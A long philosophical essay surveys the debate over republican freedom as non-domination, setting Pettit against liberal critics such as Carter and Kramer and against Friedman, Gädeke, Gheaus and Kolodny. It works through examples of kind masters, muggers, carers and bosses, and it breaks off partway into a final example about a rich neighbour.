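The liberal account also seems too lenient in one case. Suppose a slave grew up watching other masters whip people for speaking out, so she keeps quiet for forty years in front of a master who would never have touched her. Carter has to say that she was free all along to speak and go unpunished. He would add that she did not keep quiet freely, because he distinguishes being free to act from acting freely. He illustrates this with Goebbels's remark that anyone is free to write what he likes if he is not afraid of the concentration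 camp. In Carter's view, frightened and fearless writers had the same freedom to write, up to the moment of arrest, but the frightened ones did not stay silent freely.

The distinction is useful, but Carter's measure of freedom leaves out the damage done to this slave. He thinks empty threats matter little in politics, because people soon stop obeying a ruler who never carries out his threats. That is probably true of governments, but less obviously true of a household, where a gentle master can benefit for a lifetime from the fear that harsher men have created. Pettit can easily account for the case, since her master could have whipped her and she knew it.

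### Pettit's reply

Pettit's *Freedom and Probability* (2008) is a reply to the probability view that Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson defended in *Freedom from Fear*. Goodin and Jackson imagined someone who wants to paint a house white in a city that forbids it, and asked when the owner should begin to fear interference. They thought it was too early when a constable might merely possibly come, and too late when he was already knocking at the door. They concluded that the owner should fear interference once the constable is likely to come, and defined freedom as "the absence of any probable external impediments to action" (quoted in Goldwater).

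Pettit answers that it matters whether others can interfere with impunity, and not how likely they are to do so. His reasoning can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. Someone who can interfere at will has two options, to interfere or to hold back.
2. Affection, good temper or firm principles may make them unlikely to interfere, but both options remain in their hands.
3. An effective check is different, because it takes away the option of interfering with impunity.
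4. If only a powerful person's goodwill keeps someone's options open, she has those options by that person's leave.
5. Someone who has her options only by another's leave is not free, however unlikely that person is to withdraw it.

On this argument, comparing the slave's 1% chance of interference with the citizen's 10% does not show who is freer. The slave's chance is low because her master is well disposed, while the citizen's is high even though the returned police hold her attackers to account. The argument also rules out Waldron's reading that Pettit was really talking about probability.

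A liberal can accept the first four steps but denies the fifth. Pettit supports the fifth mainly with the ingratiation argument, which is least convincing when the goodwill is permanent and nobody has to earn it, as with the slave whose master is kind whatever she does. In her case the reply restates the disagreement, though it does show where the disagreement lies. The reply has more force when the slave has to defer to her master, but the liberal already agrees that she has lost freedom in that case.

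The third step also has a problem. Laws usually make attacks less likely, not impossible, by making attackers afraid of punishment. A master's affection also makes attacks less likely. Pettit therefore has to explain why people are free when others hold back for fear of the police but not when they hold back out of kindness. He can say that citizens share control of the police, while the slave has no control over her master's feelings. This is a real difference, but a liberal can agree that such control is valuable without agreeing that freedom consists in it.

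In the Carter and Costella interview, Carter complains that republicans change positions when liberals press them. He says their view sometimes reduces to the liberal one, sometimes implies that virtually everyone is unfree, and sometimes becomes a view about people's legal standing. The complaint is partly fair to Pettit, who treats freedom as both a feature of choices and a standing that persons have. But a theory can include both if its proponents specify which one they mean.

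Harbour (2012) argues in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* that Pettit's response to Carter and Kramer leaves him with two unattractive options. He must either concede that domination does not limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her best interests, or accept that people can be forced to be free, which he explicitly wants to avoid.

The difficulty emerges when we ask why a master's power is objectionable. If the reason is that he need not respect his slave's interests as she sees them, then a slave who sincerely believes that his rule is good for her has lost no freedom, and Pettit faces the same problem as with the prisoner who comes to like his cell. If the reason is instead that he need not respect her true interests, whether or not she recognises them, then a master who forced her to do what was truly good for her would leave her free, which is what Berlin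 feared from positive liberty.

Pettit can answer the difficulty as stated by using his later language of control. A contented slave approves of her master, but her approval does not count as control because she can't direct or dismiss him as Andrea can Bob. But this answer gives the liberal no new reason to think that a power nobody will use takes away freedom. Harbour does not side with the liberals. He agrees with Pettit that a dominated person may keep her negative liberty, and concludes that neither side has explained the liberty she loses.

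### Whether a slave could ever escape interference

Pettit, Carter and Kramer all grant that a slave could in principle go through life without actual interference. Goldwater thinks Carter and Kramer should not have conceded this. In his view, the ordinary idea of non-interference explains why every slave is unfree, with no need for probabilities.

His comparison with a prisoner who sits still depends on what counts as actual interference. The walls would stop the prisoner only if he tried to leave, but they would do so because of how they actually are, just as glass is actually fragile even when nothing is breaking it. Goldwater adds that a ring of guards would interfere with the prisoner just as the walls do, and that an enforced law interferes with people who never break it.

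Goldwater then asks whether a kind master would let his slave take a job elsewhere, refuse to have her children sold, or stop being a slave. If he would, Goldwater says, she is no longer a slave, and if he would not, he is already interfering with her. She seems to escape interference only if she never wants such things, and in that case Pettit has confused a lucky slave with a contented one. The law may also forbid her to study or to denounce slavery, and her master's permission doesn't change that, any more than a Mafia boss's permission makes someone free to commit murder. Marriage law likewise closes off many choices for Nora in *A Doll's House*, whatever Torvald allows her.

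This is a convincing account of actual slavery, and it makes Pettit's favourite example much less useful to him. It also avoids an awkward feature of Carter and Kramer's view, that slaves are reliably but only contingently less free than other people.

But Goldwater has not shown that the imagined case is impossible. A master might be willing to free his slave as soon as she asked, and she would still legally be his property until she did. Goldwater also allows that an unenforced law may leave people free, as a wall with a gap in it does, and that the same is true of guards who would let a prisoner out. If the authorities enforced the slave laws only when a master complained, and this master never would, those laws would have the same kind of gap. It is then hard to say, on Goldwater's own account, what is interfering with her.

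His argument also applies only where some rule or barrier is already in place, as when the law forbids a slave to leave. It does not explain what a worker has lost if her employer could dismiss her for her opinions but never would, since no rule stops her from speaking.

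## The view that domination requires use of power or a social structure behind it

Pettit can explain what that worker has lost, since he thinks her employer's power to dismiss her is enough to dominate her. His critics, including several feminists, argue that if the mere ability to interfere were enough, nearly everyone would dominate somebody. Some count it as domination only when someone uses power over another person, or abuses it. Others accept that a person can dominate others without using power over them, provided laws or customs keep that power in place.

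### Strong people, good talkers and carers

The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman argued in 2008 that Pettit's definition finds domination in too many places. A muscular man can overpower the weaker people around him even while he minds his own business, and a persuasive woman can talk gullible acquaintances out of their savings. If having such an ability is enough for domination, both of them dominate their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a state whose main job was to reduce domination would then have reason to make people less strong or less persuasive. Friedman would count only "actual or attempted arbitrary interference" as domination.

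She is especially concerned about carers. Someone who cleans an old man's wounds could infect them instead, and someone who helps him up the stairs could throw him down. Pettit accepts that, on his definition, caring and uncaring parents alike dominate their children where there is no law. Eva Kittay, who writes about dependence and care, holds instead that unequal power over a dependent person is domination only if the carer abuses it, by breaking moral standards or damaging the person's best interests. Her condition is abuse rather than use, which matters because carers cannot avoid using their power. For example, a nurse who holds a confused patient's arm still while she changes his dressing overrides what he wants at that moment.

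Kittay's proposal implies that the nurse does not dominate, but it may imply the same about people Kittay would want to count as dominating. A husband who makes all his wife's decisions, and makes them well, may never damage her best interests. Kittay could reply that running her own life is one of those interests. But then he damages that interest by holding the power, however well he uses it, and Kittay's view becomes close to Pettit's.

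Pettit's supporters have a different answer to the examples of strength. They care whether someone can interfere with impunity, not whether interference is physically possible. The muscular man can hit his neighbour, but in a well-policed street he can't do it without risking arrest. M. Victoria Costa, who defends Pettit against several feminist objections, applies the same thought to the home, where laws against beating a spouse or a child reduce domination by making violence risky. Honest persuasion is not interference in Pettit's sense, so only the persuasive woman's ability to deceive people counts, and fraud laws give her some reason not to use it.

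This deals with most of the neighbours Friedman discusses, but not all of the carers. Carers do much of their work in private, where the law doesn't reach very well, so on Pettit's account even excellent carers will keep some dominating power.

### Women who stay out of trouble

Costa also objects to Friedman's remedy. If domination requires actual or attempted interference, a woman who keeps a dangerous husband at bay by "seduction, ingratiation, [or] avoidance" does not suffer it, and she has less to complain of the more skilfully she manages him. Cécile Laborde, another republican, thinks feminists should value the concept of domination because it picks out the "mere condition of being vulnerable".

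*Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* considers whether the same idea could explain the unfreedom of women and members of racial minorities who live in fear of attack. Quentin Skinner wrote that people in servitude try to anticipate their masters' wishes and lower their ambitions accordingly, even when their masters leave them alone. Someone who takes the long way home every night to avoid a certain street is also adjusting her life to what other people might do.

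Friedman has a partial answer. A husband who has made it clear that he will hit his wife if she defies him has already threatened her, and a credible threat is interference. So Costa's example counts against Friedman only if the husband has made no threat and his wife has worked out what he might do. There are surely many such marriages, and it would be strange to call a wife in one of them undominated because she recognized the danger before he threatened her.

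But the power over Costa's women does burden them, because they put effort into managing it. The slave whose master will stay kind however she behaves has no such burden. Costa shows that a person can suffer domination when nobody interferes with her, but not that a power dominates someone whose life it doesn't affect in any way.

### A bully, a senator and an explorer

The political scientist Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but, as everyone knows, beats up only black children. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Shapiro makes the same point about Joe McCarthy, the anti-communist US senator of the 1950s. McCarthy had as much power to interfere with right-wing Americans as with left-wing ones, but people on the left had far more reason to fear him. Shapiro concludes that a capacity to interfere only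 "creates the potential for domination" (quoted in Gädeke).

Pettit can reply that domination need not be the only thing wrong in the playground. The black children suffer beatings, racism and well-founded fear on top of the bully's power, so they are much worse off even if he has the same power over everyone. The white children are also less safe than they look, because one who stood up for a black classmate would escape harm only if the bully chose to leave her alone.

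Shapiro comes close to admitting this. According to the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination, he allows that people can be vulnerable to domination without yet suffering it, and he regards that vulnerability as an injustice too. The white children therefore have a legitimate complaint about the bully whether he already dominates them, as Pettit says, or could easily come to dominate them, as Shapiro says. Either way, a head teacher would have the same reason to take the bully's power away.

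Another example, based on history, also challenges Pettit's view. Suppose that Columbus had sailed around the edges of the Americas without landing, and had never used his power to exploit and destroy the societies there. Few people would call this European domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example and links it to Corey Katz's proposal to define domination by the unjust harm that people suffer when they cannot resist. Katz wants a definition that covers future generations, whom people alive now can harm badly but have no relationship with.

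The case is less clear than it looks, because it changes more than whether Columbus used his power. A few passing ships whose crews never learned who lived ashore would hardly meet Pettit's conditions that the power be ready for use and that its holder know of it. Suppose instead that a war fleet had anchored off a coastal town for a year with its guns aimed at the houses, and had done nothing. The townspeople could reasonably have said that they now had a master. "European domination" also names a period of history, and people generally name periods after what happened in them.

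### Power that someone has used before

Thomas Wartenberg takes a position between Friedman's and Pettit's. In his view, using power can "condition" a relationship long afterwards, so that the holder still dominates people while leaving the power unused. The earlier use need not have been against the same person. A black child whom the bully has never touched behaves differently around him because she has seen him beat other black children. Nothing similar has happened to the white children, so Wartenberg can explain why the bully seems to dominate only some of his schoolmates.

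He can also account for Costa's women, provided their husbands, or other husbands they know of, have been violent before. The slave who kept quiet for forty years because she had seen other masters use the whip fits his view better than Carter's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers have paid little attention to how recent the earlier use of power must be. It is also unclear why earlier use should matter. Suppose a new employer who has never dismissed anyone sacks a clerk on Tuesday for answering back, and the rest of the staff become careful. On Wartenberg's view she begins to dominate them on Tuesday, although she could have sacked any of them on Monday. He may accept that, since their working lives have changed. But if she had sacked nobody and the staff believed a false rumour that she had, they would become just as careful. If she would still dominate them, domination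 does not require any earlier use of power. If she would not, then whether equally frightened staff are dominated depends on an event they cannot check. People's reasonable expectations therefore seem to matter more than whether the employer has used her power before.

Expectations, in turn, come partly from what a society thinks of the people under someone's power. Melvin Rogers studies nineteenth-century black American republicans such as Martin Delany and Maria Stewart, who objected both to the power white Americans held and to how they regarded black people. American slavery rested on a belief that black people were inferior, and Rogers argues that legal checks on slaveholders, though necessary, could not by themselves undo that belief.

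### The mugger in the park

Gädeke begins with an example in which a mugger in a park points a gun at you and demands your valuables. Pettit says that the mugger dominates you. Gädeke asks whether he also dominates others, such as a man sunbathing on the grass who has not noticed him. If the ability to shoot is enough for domination, the mugger dominates the sunbather as much as he dominates you. The political theorist Henry Richardson had made a similar objection, that a kidnapper does not dominate all his potential victims, since these might include everyone. But if the mugger dominates only you, he does so because he is pointing the gun at you. That is interference, so republicans would have nothing to add to what liberals already say.

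Pettit's conditions exclude people at the far end of the park whom the mugger has not noticed, but anyone he has glanced at still counts as dominated.

Gädeke distinguishes between two sorts of capacity. The mugger's is opportunistic, because it depends on the dusk, the gun and the lack of witnesses, and it vanishes when a police officer arrives. A husband's power under patriarchal marriage law is robust. The law restricts his wife's work, leaves her financially dependent on him and lets him force sex on her. He keeps these powers even if she is stronger than he is or the neighbours hear her shouting. Likewise, the state will enforce a master's ownership even if the slave is stronger and cleverer. Gädeke concludes that only a capacity backed by social norms and practices can amount to domination.

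Such norms need not be laws. In one of Gädeke's examples, a society forbids rape but treats a woman's refusal as part of flirting, and its courts almost never convict. Although no statute grants it, men there have robust power over women because many other people, including some women, go along with the custom. Gädeke borrows Wartenberg's term "peripheral agents" for these people, who do not dominate any particular woman but help sustain men's power over women. On her account, every dominating relationship therefore involves third parties.

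Social backing is necessary for domination but not sufficient. A judge's power comes from social rules, but if effective controls constrain her, she does not necessarily dominate the people she sentences.

Gädeke agrees with Pettit, against Friedman, that someone can dominate without using his power, because she sees domination as a position he occupies rather than something he does. If a husband under patriarchal law rapes his wife, he makes her life far worse, but Gädeke attributes the difference to the injury and trauma, not to increased domination. This suggests an answer to Shnayderman's puzzle about the two slaves. Their masters dominate them equally, but the slave whose master uses his powers every week is much worse off.

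### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies Pettit's, Friedman's and Gädeke's accounts to five cases and asks whether anyone or anything dominates the potential victim.

| Case | Pettit | Friedman | Gädeke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A mugger whom the police have yet to catch holds up a man | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same mugger notices another man and leaves him alone | Yes | No | No |
| Where society tolerates the mugging of women, an armed stranger notices a woman and leaves her alone | Yes | No | Yes |
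| In the same society, the stranger has not noticed her | No, but she is at risk | No | Yes, through the society's norms |
| A husband has power under patriarchal law that he never uses | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row is the hardest case for Gädeke, because a man with a gun to his head is as much at another person's mercy as anyone can be. She grants that the mugger takes away some of the victim's freedom of choice. But she denies that the mugger lowers the victim's standing as a person, because society still treats the victim as someone whom nobody may rob, and confirms this when a court convicts the mugger. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports her view. A man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaveholder and could beat him to death. It sounds odd to say that he dominates the slaveholder when the law treats the escaped man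 as property and will help to hunt him down.

One could still say that the robber dominates the slaveholder for five minutes, even though slavery dominates the robber for life. Gädeke calls this kind of view "ecumenical" and attributes a version of it to Pettit. Her main argument against it is that no state can prevent every crime, and good institutions can only make opportunistic attacks unlikely. If every such opportunity counted as domination, freedom from domination would just mean that interference is unlikely, as Waldron and the probability theorists had already argued. She also warns that in a racist and sexist society, the ecumenical view puts a white man who mugs a black woman on a par with a black woman who mugs a white man.

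Her warning about racism is less persuasive than her argument about crime. Pettit can reply to the warning that both muggings are domination and that racism makes one of them part of something much larger. The argument about crime is harder for him to answer because it explains why republicans want to change the relations between people as well as deter attackers.

Pettit might reply that he already accounts for social context when he says that a dominator can interfere "with impunity". Gädeke asks why, in that case, pepper spray or a gun would not be enough to free the mugger's victim from domination. Either would make robbing her risky. But if she lives where nobody takes women's complaints seriously, she is still someone men may rob if they can.

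Gädeke's line between opportunistic and structural capacities is less sharp than she suggests. A capacity is robust if it survives changes of circumstance, which is a matter of degree. Men's power is robust if courts convict one rapist in a hundred, but not if they convict nearly all of them. Somewhere between those conviction rates is a threshold at which an opportunistic capacity becomes a structural one, and that threshold looks very much like the probability Gädeke wanted to keep out of the definition.

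### Norms without a master

Gädeke goes further than Pettit, as the fourth row of the table shows. She describes a woman in a sexist society who avoids men altogether. The woman works on a helpdesk for women and lives in a women's community, so no particular man is in a position to interfere with her. She still passes advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars and hears strangers comment on her looks, and she has no say in the norms that define her. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. Pettit would say the woman is only at risk, because the structures around her make it easier for someone to dominate her but do not dominate her themselves.

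Frank Lovett defends Pettit's side with a story that the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells. A country's property law allows people to own human beings, but nobody there owns any. Some inhabitants later import slaves, then repent and free them. Lovett expects readers to agree that there was domination only while there were slaves, even though the law never changed.

Most readers will probably agree, but the story lacks an element of Gädeke's example, because before the slaves arrive the law does not mark anyone living in the country as a possible slave. Suppose instead that the law let citizens enslave any red-haired person they caught, but no one had yet done so. Red-haired people would already have a serious complaint about their position. Whether to call that position domination or exposure to domination is partly a matter of words, as it was with Shapiro's white children.

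It matters more how much a "structure" covers. Rafeeq Hasan, who goes further than Gädeke, holds that individuals as such never dominate, and that slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had ever regarded it as legitimate. That seems hard to accept, since the slaves would have been no freer. Gädeke avoids this conclusion by interpreting structure broadly. She counts even a state of nature as a structure that empowers the strong, because people could have set up institutions to restrain them and have not. Where gangs rule a district that the police have abandoned, she asks who allowed that to happen. This is sensible, but it brings her closer to Pettit, since the lack of a check on someone's power can now count as the structure behind it.

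She says that domination between two people with no society around them is imaginable only on an island with two inhabitants. She leaves aside a deity or an alien powerful enough to control people without anyone's support, because she is describing a social practice among humans. Her argument therefore does not rule out domination by such a being.

Republicans may find her account useful even if they do not accept all of it. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that it undermines some of Kolodny's objections to them. The account also applies to the worker whose employer never dismisses anyone. If the law lets employers sack people for their opinions, and other employers, courts and customers treat this as normal, then her society has given him a power over people in her position, which is more than a lucky opportunity to hurt her.

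### Parents and children

Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, returns to the case of carers, which worried Friedman and Kittay. She agrees with Pettit that parents dominate their children even if they never misuse their power, but she argues that removing all of this power would do the children more harm than good.

Gheaus first has to decide what makes power over a child arbitrary. Pettit's later test, whether people control the power they are under, does not suit a two-year-old. So Gheaus uses an earlier version of his view, on which power over someone is arbitrary if it does not have to serve that person's interests. A child has interests in her well-being, such as health care and close relationships. She also has an interest in growing into someone who can run her own life, and in making whatever choices she is already mature enough to make.

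By this standard, parents have more power than their children need them to have. Many countries let parents refuse vaccinations that would benefit a child. Parents can also end a child's friendship with a neighbour, dismiss a nanny she loves, or move house to keep her away from someone. Gheaus objects most strongly to this power to exclude other people, because it makes parents either the only source of lasting care or the gatekeepers to every other source.

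Parents have to keep some of their power over their children. They make many small decisions without time to weigh them, and they will sometimes choose the outing they prefer over the one that would be better for the child. Families also have to share meals, pastimes and a home, which is possible only if a parent's wishes sometimes come first. An authority could rule out every misuse of this discretion only by watching the family constantly, which would destroy the intimacy children need. Gheaus concludes that children have an interest in growing up with people who hold some dominating power over them, but not in having that power used against them.

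This makes parents very different from kind masters. Gheaus points out in *Having slaves and raising children* that a benevolent slaveholder who has read Pettit can free his slaves, but a parent who handed her child over to the state would hardly help the child. No single parent can solve the problem, so societies have to change the rules of child-rearing.

One possible change is to license only the best available parents, but Gheaus sees serious obstacles to this, because experts disagree about what good parenting is and enforcement could separate children from parents they love. She also rejects John Ferejohn's suggestion of relying on parents' virtue, since republicans do not accept a ruler's good character as a safeguard. She would rather divide power over children, much as constitutions divide state power. All children would go to day care from an early age and have something like secular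 godparents, and no carer could shut out another except for the child's sake. A child whose parents failed her could then turn to another adult who knew her well.

Kittay could support much of this as protection against abuse, and Gheaus accepts that liberals may favour many of the same reforms. They would disagree about a child whose parents are excellent and certain to remain so. Suppose having a godparent would make her very slightly worse off, because she would rather spend the time at home. Kittay would see no domination to reduce. Gheaus says republicans should be willing to sacrifice some of a child's other interests to reduce domination, so they would still have a reason to appoint the godparent. That reason looks weak if the parents are certain never to misuse their power. In practice nobody can identify such parents in advance, but that is an argument from risk, which liberals can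 also use.

Gheaus's answer to Friedman is more successful. Friedman's objection about carers relies heavily on the assumption that calling someone's power dominating condemns her for having it. If some domination is justified, a republican can say that a devoted nurse dominates her patient a little without suggesting that she should stop nursing him or feel guilty. The drawback is that we can then no longer infer from the fact that someone is dominated that anyone has done wrong, or that the dominated person would be better off if no one had that power over him.

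## The view that the wrong is social inferiority

Niko Kolodny agrees with republicans that slaves, and wives controlled by their husbands, have a complaint that liberals tend to miss. But he thinks republicans have misunderstood it. In his view, a slave objects to another person's standing above her, and her master's ability to interfere matters mainly because it helps to place him above her. He criticised republicans along these lines in a 2019 chapter, "Being Under the Power of Others", and then in his book *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2023), which traces ideas as different as democracy and the objection to corruption to a claim that no one should stand above or below anyone else. In a short article also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) says that the revival of republican and Kantian thought inspired him.

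### Complaints about bosses

Kolodny reaches his view by elimination. People can ask others to make their lives better, where that is fair and not too burdensome, and they can ask others to keep off their bodies and property. He argues that some familiar complaints fit neither request. He takes his examples from work in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a paper he wrote while the book was in progress.

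Suppose a boss has equally good business reasons to dismiss an employee and to keep him, so simply dismissing him would not be wrong. Instead, the boss says he will dismiss the employee unless he washes the boss's car. This seems wrong, even though the employee had no claim to the job, now has a way to keep it, and nobody has touched his body or property. Kolodny's explanation is that the boss is already the employee's superior, and people can accept that only if the boss uses his position for the purposes that justify it, which don't include getting his car washed.

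A boss who, for no reason, gives one worker two hours of overtime and another none also seems to wrong the second worker. But a driver who picks up one hitchhiker doesn't have to pick up the next. Kolodny concludes that unequal treatment is objectionable mainly when it comes from someone with power and authority over the people affected.

Kolodny uses the car example to argue that Pettit's definition of domination is too narrow, because the boss does not interfere with the employee's choice. He doubts that "interference in choice" is a separate complaint, and thinks it always turns out to be a complaint about someone's body or property, or about having worse options than others owe them. Icardi replies that the boss's demand removes the option of keeping the job and leaving the car dirty. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) says he fears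 that she has misrepresented the example.

The answer depends on whether the boss was already going to dismiss the employee, which the example leaves open. If so, the demand gives the employee an extra option. If not, it takes one away, and Pettit can call it interference, since his definition concerns people's options and not what others owe them.

### How one person comes to stand above another

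Kolodny holds that one person can be another's inferior only in an ongoing relationship between natural persons, in which one ranks above the other. He thinks it would be a "category mistake" to ask whether you rank above or below Procter and Gamble, and presumably the same is true of a machine. But you can rank below the individuals in a group, as a slave whom a family owns jointly ranks below each of its members.

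Pettit sorts Kolodny's sources of inferiority into three kinds. The most obvious is power over another person, such as a master's power over his slave. Pettit calls this dominating power, though Kolodny also includes the power to withhold goods from someone or to shape their surroundings.

Another source is comparative power, having more power than someone else over third parties. In a caste society, there may be no high-caste person who has power over a particular low-caste person, but each can get others to do things that she can't. Kolodny discusses an example of Gädeke's in which a cab driver passes a person of colour and stops for a white person further back. He adds that the same ranking could exist in a society without cabs, where people gave lifts only to white hitchhikers. Refusing someone a lift hardly counts as interference, but white people there have a power that black people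 lack.

People can also rank lower because others show them less regard, meaning less respect, courtesy and willingness to serve their interests. Suppose a law sets harsher punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, but both punishments deter attackers equally well. Black people are then as safe as white people, but the law still treats them as inferiors.

Kolodny uses these examples to argue that Gädeke's account of domination is really an account of inferiority. Gädeke denies that a mugger dominates his victim when the robbery does not express unequal status, and she finds domination in the life of a woman whom no particular man can interfere with. Kolodny takes this as evidence that non-domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, one about preventing interference by others and one about rank. His reading fits the woman on the helpdesk well, but it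 fits the husband under patriarchal law less well, because Gädeke holds that the husband's power to interfere with his wife is part of why he dominates her.

Almost everyone ranks below someone in one of these ways, so Kolodny has to explain when it matters. He thinks an inequality counts for little or nothing if something tempers it. A flight attendant's authority over passengers ends with the flight, and a teacher can give pupils only certain kinds of orders. An inequality also matters less if the weaker party can easily leave, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship. Haggling in a market is mostly harmless even when one side has more bargaining power, because the other side may have more tomorrow and neither takes orders. Employment is different because an employee is paid to obey.

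### Whether everybody dominates everybody

Kolodny's main objection to republicans is that they ask for an insulation from other people that no society could provide. As he describes their view, any will, including a group's, dominates you if it can encroach on you, however firmly it restrains itself. If everyone else in your town joined forces against you, you couldn't stop them, so by this standard they already dominate you. A larger group could restrain them, but then nothing would restrain the larger group. Kolodny, drawing on Thomas Simpson, says that republicans "close off all avenues of escape".

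In a review of the book, *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) calls this a serious challenge and says the republican complaint may be impossible to satisfy. A claim against inferiority is easier to satisfy, because a crowd that has never formed is not a person and does not rank above anyone.

Pettit answers that Kolodny has misrepresented republicans by confusing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* your landlord to evict you tonight, whereas it is only possible *that* the people of your town will form a mob. The landlord already has his power, so it is a concern however unlikely he is to use it. Because the mob does not exist, it has no power over you and is a concern only to the extent that it is likely to form. Pettit adds that Kolodny comes close to this distinction when he writes that power over people includes what someone can do to them.

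Pettit's reply answers the charge as Kolodny puts it, since most people do not live under the power of an organised crowd. It is less reassuring for an unpopular minority whose neighbours, like the racists in Pettit's café, all know that they would back one another up. By Pettit's own standard, those neighbours already dominate the minority. That seems right, but it makes domination more common than his reply to Kolodny suggests.

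Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about the meaning of "mastery" and "servitude". Kolodny says that the words refer to subordination to another person. Pettit says that a master is someone with power over others, and that this power usually gives the master his high rank. The example of slavery can't settle the disagreement, because its wrongness is "heavily overdetermined", a phrase of Jake Zuehl's that Pettit quotes.

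### Power that nobody uses, welcomes or fears

So far, a large enough inequality of power might seem sufficient to make someone an inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny adds a further condition in the book. He calls the stronger party Hyman and the weaker one Loman, and Hyman's power puts Loman beneath him only if at least one of these things is true:

- Hyman exercises the power.
- Hyman endorses it. He might welcome it, exploit it by accepting gifts from people anxious to placate him, want Loman to submit to it, or want others to think more highly of him because of it.
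- Loman submits to it. He might fear its use, feel grateful that Hyman does not use it, or just act as if he felt these things.

If so, unused power need not subordinate anyone. Icardi reads Kolodny this way and says that Kramer's strong recluse would not make inferiors of his neighbours. The kind master is more likely to make inferiors of his slaves. He keeps them, lives off their work and probably enjoys their gratitude, so he endorses his power even if he never whips anyone. To stop being their superior, he would have to refuse nearly everything his position brings him, and they would have to feel neither fear nor gratitude.

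Not all of Kolodny's writings fit this reading. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he says that inferiority can consist in one person having more power over another than the other has over them. The definition he gives there does not require anyone to use, welcome or fear the power. He may have changed his mind by the time he finished the book. But Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, reports a passage of the book about people who discover that they had been inferiors without anyone recognising it. Kolodny expects some of them to complain about the time before they found out. Wilson, however, confirms that the book puts great weight on whether powerful people endorse their power.

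These reports are compatible if the weaker party does not have to notice anything. An employer who reads a clerk's private letters is using his power over her, even if she never finds out and he has never thought about which of them ranks higher. Pettit excludes such cases when he calls subordination "essentially subjective". He presumes that Hyman must use or endorse his power in a way that Loman notices, but the list he quotes does not include that requirement. Without it, Kolodny's view in the book seems to be that power subordinates one person to another only when it shows in someone's conduct or attitudes, so a power that nobody used, welcomed or submitted to would subordinate nobody.

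### What each ideal asks of the state

Pettit draws three contrasts between domination and subordination. Subordination has more sources, since people can rank low even when no one has the power to interfere with them. It also depends on people's attitudes and conduct, whereas domination can exist without either party doing or feeling anything. Finally, subordination becomes clearly objectionable when nothing tempers it, and domination does when it extends to the basic liberties.

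Pettit thinks the contrast over attitudes matters most for relations between citizens. He argues that good will could end subordination without any change in the law, though it cannot end domination. Nora's problem, as Kolodny describes it, would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed to her and perhaps even regretted his power over her. Kolodny wants the state to protect wives and employees and to combat caste, but Pettit thinks Kolodny's theory gives him a much weaker case for this.

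Pettit also finds the view's implications for blame odd. Domination may be no one's fault, as when a new technology makes a worker's skills worthless and leaves her at the mercy of the one firm still hiring. She can complain to the state because it could help her, without accusing it of causing her trouble. But someone is nearly always to blame for subordination, and Pettit says this can include the weaker party, who could have ended it by being indifferent or defiant.

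That does not follow from the conditions he quotes, because any one of them is enough. If a slave defies his master and the master whips him, the slave has stopped submitting, but the master is still exercising his power. Torvald's regret is also not enough to remove the complaint if Nora still feels grateful to him. Kolodny can also say that the law does something good will cannot, because a right to divorce makes a marriage easier to escape, which tempers a husband's power whatever he feels about it. Pettit is still right about a marriage in which the husband neither uses nor welcomes his power and the wife does not submit to it, since Kolodny has no complaint about that power for the law to address.

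The state's own power over its citizens raises another problem. Kolodny does not think that a state can be anyone's superior, but he says that it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", so citizens might rank below their officials. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he proposes separating the office from the person who holds it. An office should exist only if it serves everyone fairly, and its holder should use no more discretion than that purpose requires. An official who takes a bribe breaks this rule even when the decision could properly have gone either way. When officials follow the rule, people are subject to the office more than to the person who holds it. In the book, Kolodny adds that officials should live under their own decisions, answer to the citizens and give them all an equal opportunity to influence what they do.

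Kolodny's formal test of equal influence is easy to pass. Two people have equal influence if their votes would have the same chance of deciding the result, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Suppose three people decide by majority. For each person, the other two can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so each has a one in two chance of casting the deciding vote. If two of them always vote together, the third never decides anything, but her influence still counts as equal under the test. Kolodny admits that the assumption that all patterns are equally likely is "utterly artificial and unrealistic".

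Pettit thinks this requires little of democracy, and he notes that Kolodny leaves open whether a state needs equal influence at all. But according to Wilson, Kolodny also wants the people to be able to choose, overrule and direct their officials, which Wilson thinks would require such things as short terms of office and large assemblies.

Pettit also asks whether a constitution would force Kolodny's conditions on officials, or whether officials could adopt them voluntarily. He suspects that Kolodny would accept the latter, in which case a conscientious ruling class could avoid subordinating anyone. Republicans want the citizens to impose such conditions on officials.

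Kolodny objects that a people able to restrain the state would itself dominate each citizen. Pettit answers by distinguishing groups that make plans from groups that only carry out plans they already have. A town council can work out how to respond to any new danger, while lifeguards on weekend duty have only a few set responses, such as one for a swimmer with cramp. He thinks the people are like the lifeguards, because the people have procedures for voting officials out and challenging them in court but none for picking on one citizen. Similarly, drivers who jointly follow the rules of the road have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Kolodny says the people could stop restraining the state and let it harm the citizen. Pettit replies that they may have no plan for that either.

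This seems to treat voting too hastily. Electing representatives is one of the people's ready-made plans, and a majority can use it to elect a party that has promised to drive out a minority. If the courts then stop that party, the minority is protected because the courts are independent, not because the people lack a plan.

### The rich neighbour

Suppose a rich woman next door has bought the loan on your café. The contract lets her demand the whole sum at any time, and if she did, you would lose the café and your home. She knows this but would never demand the money, and she takes no pride in being able to.

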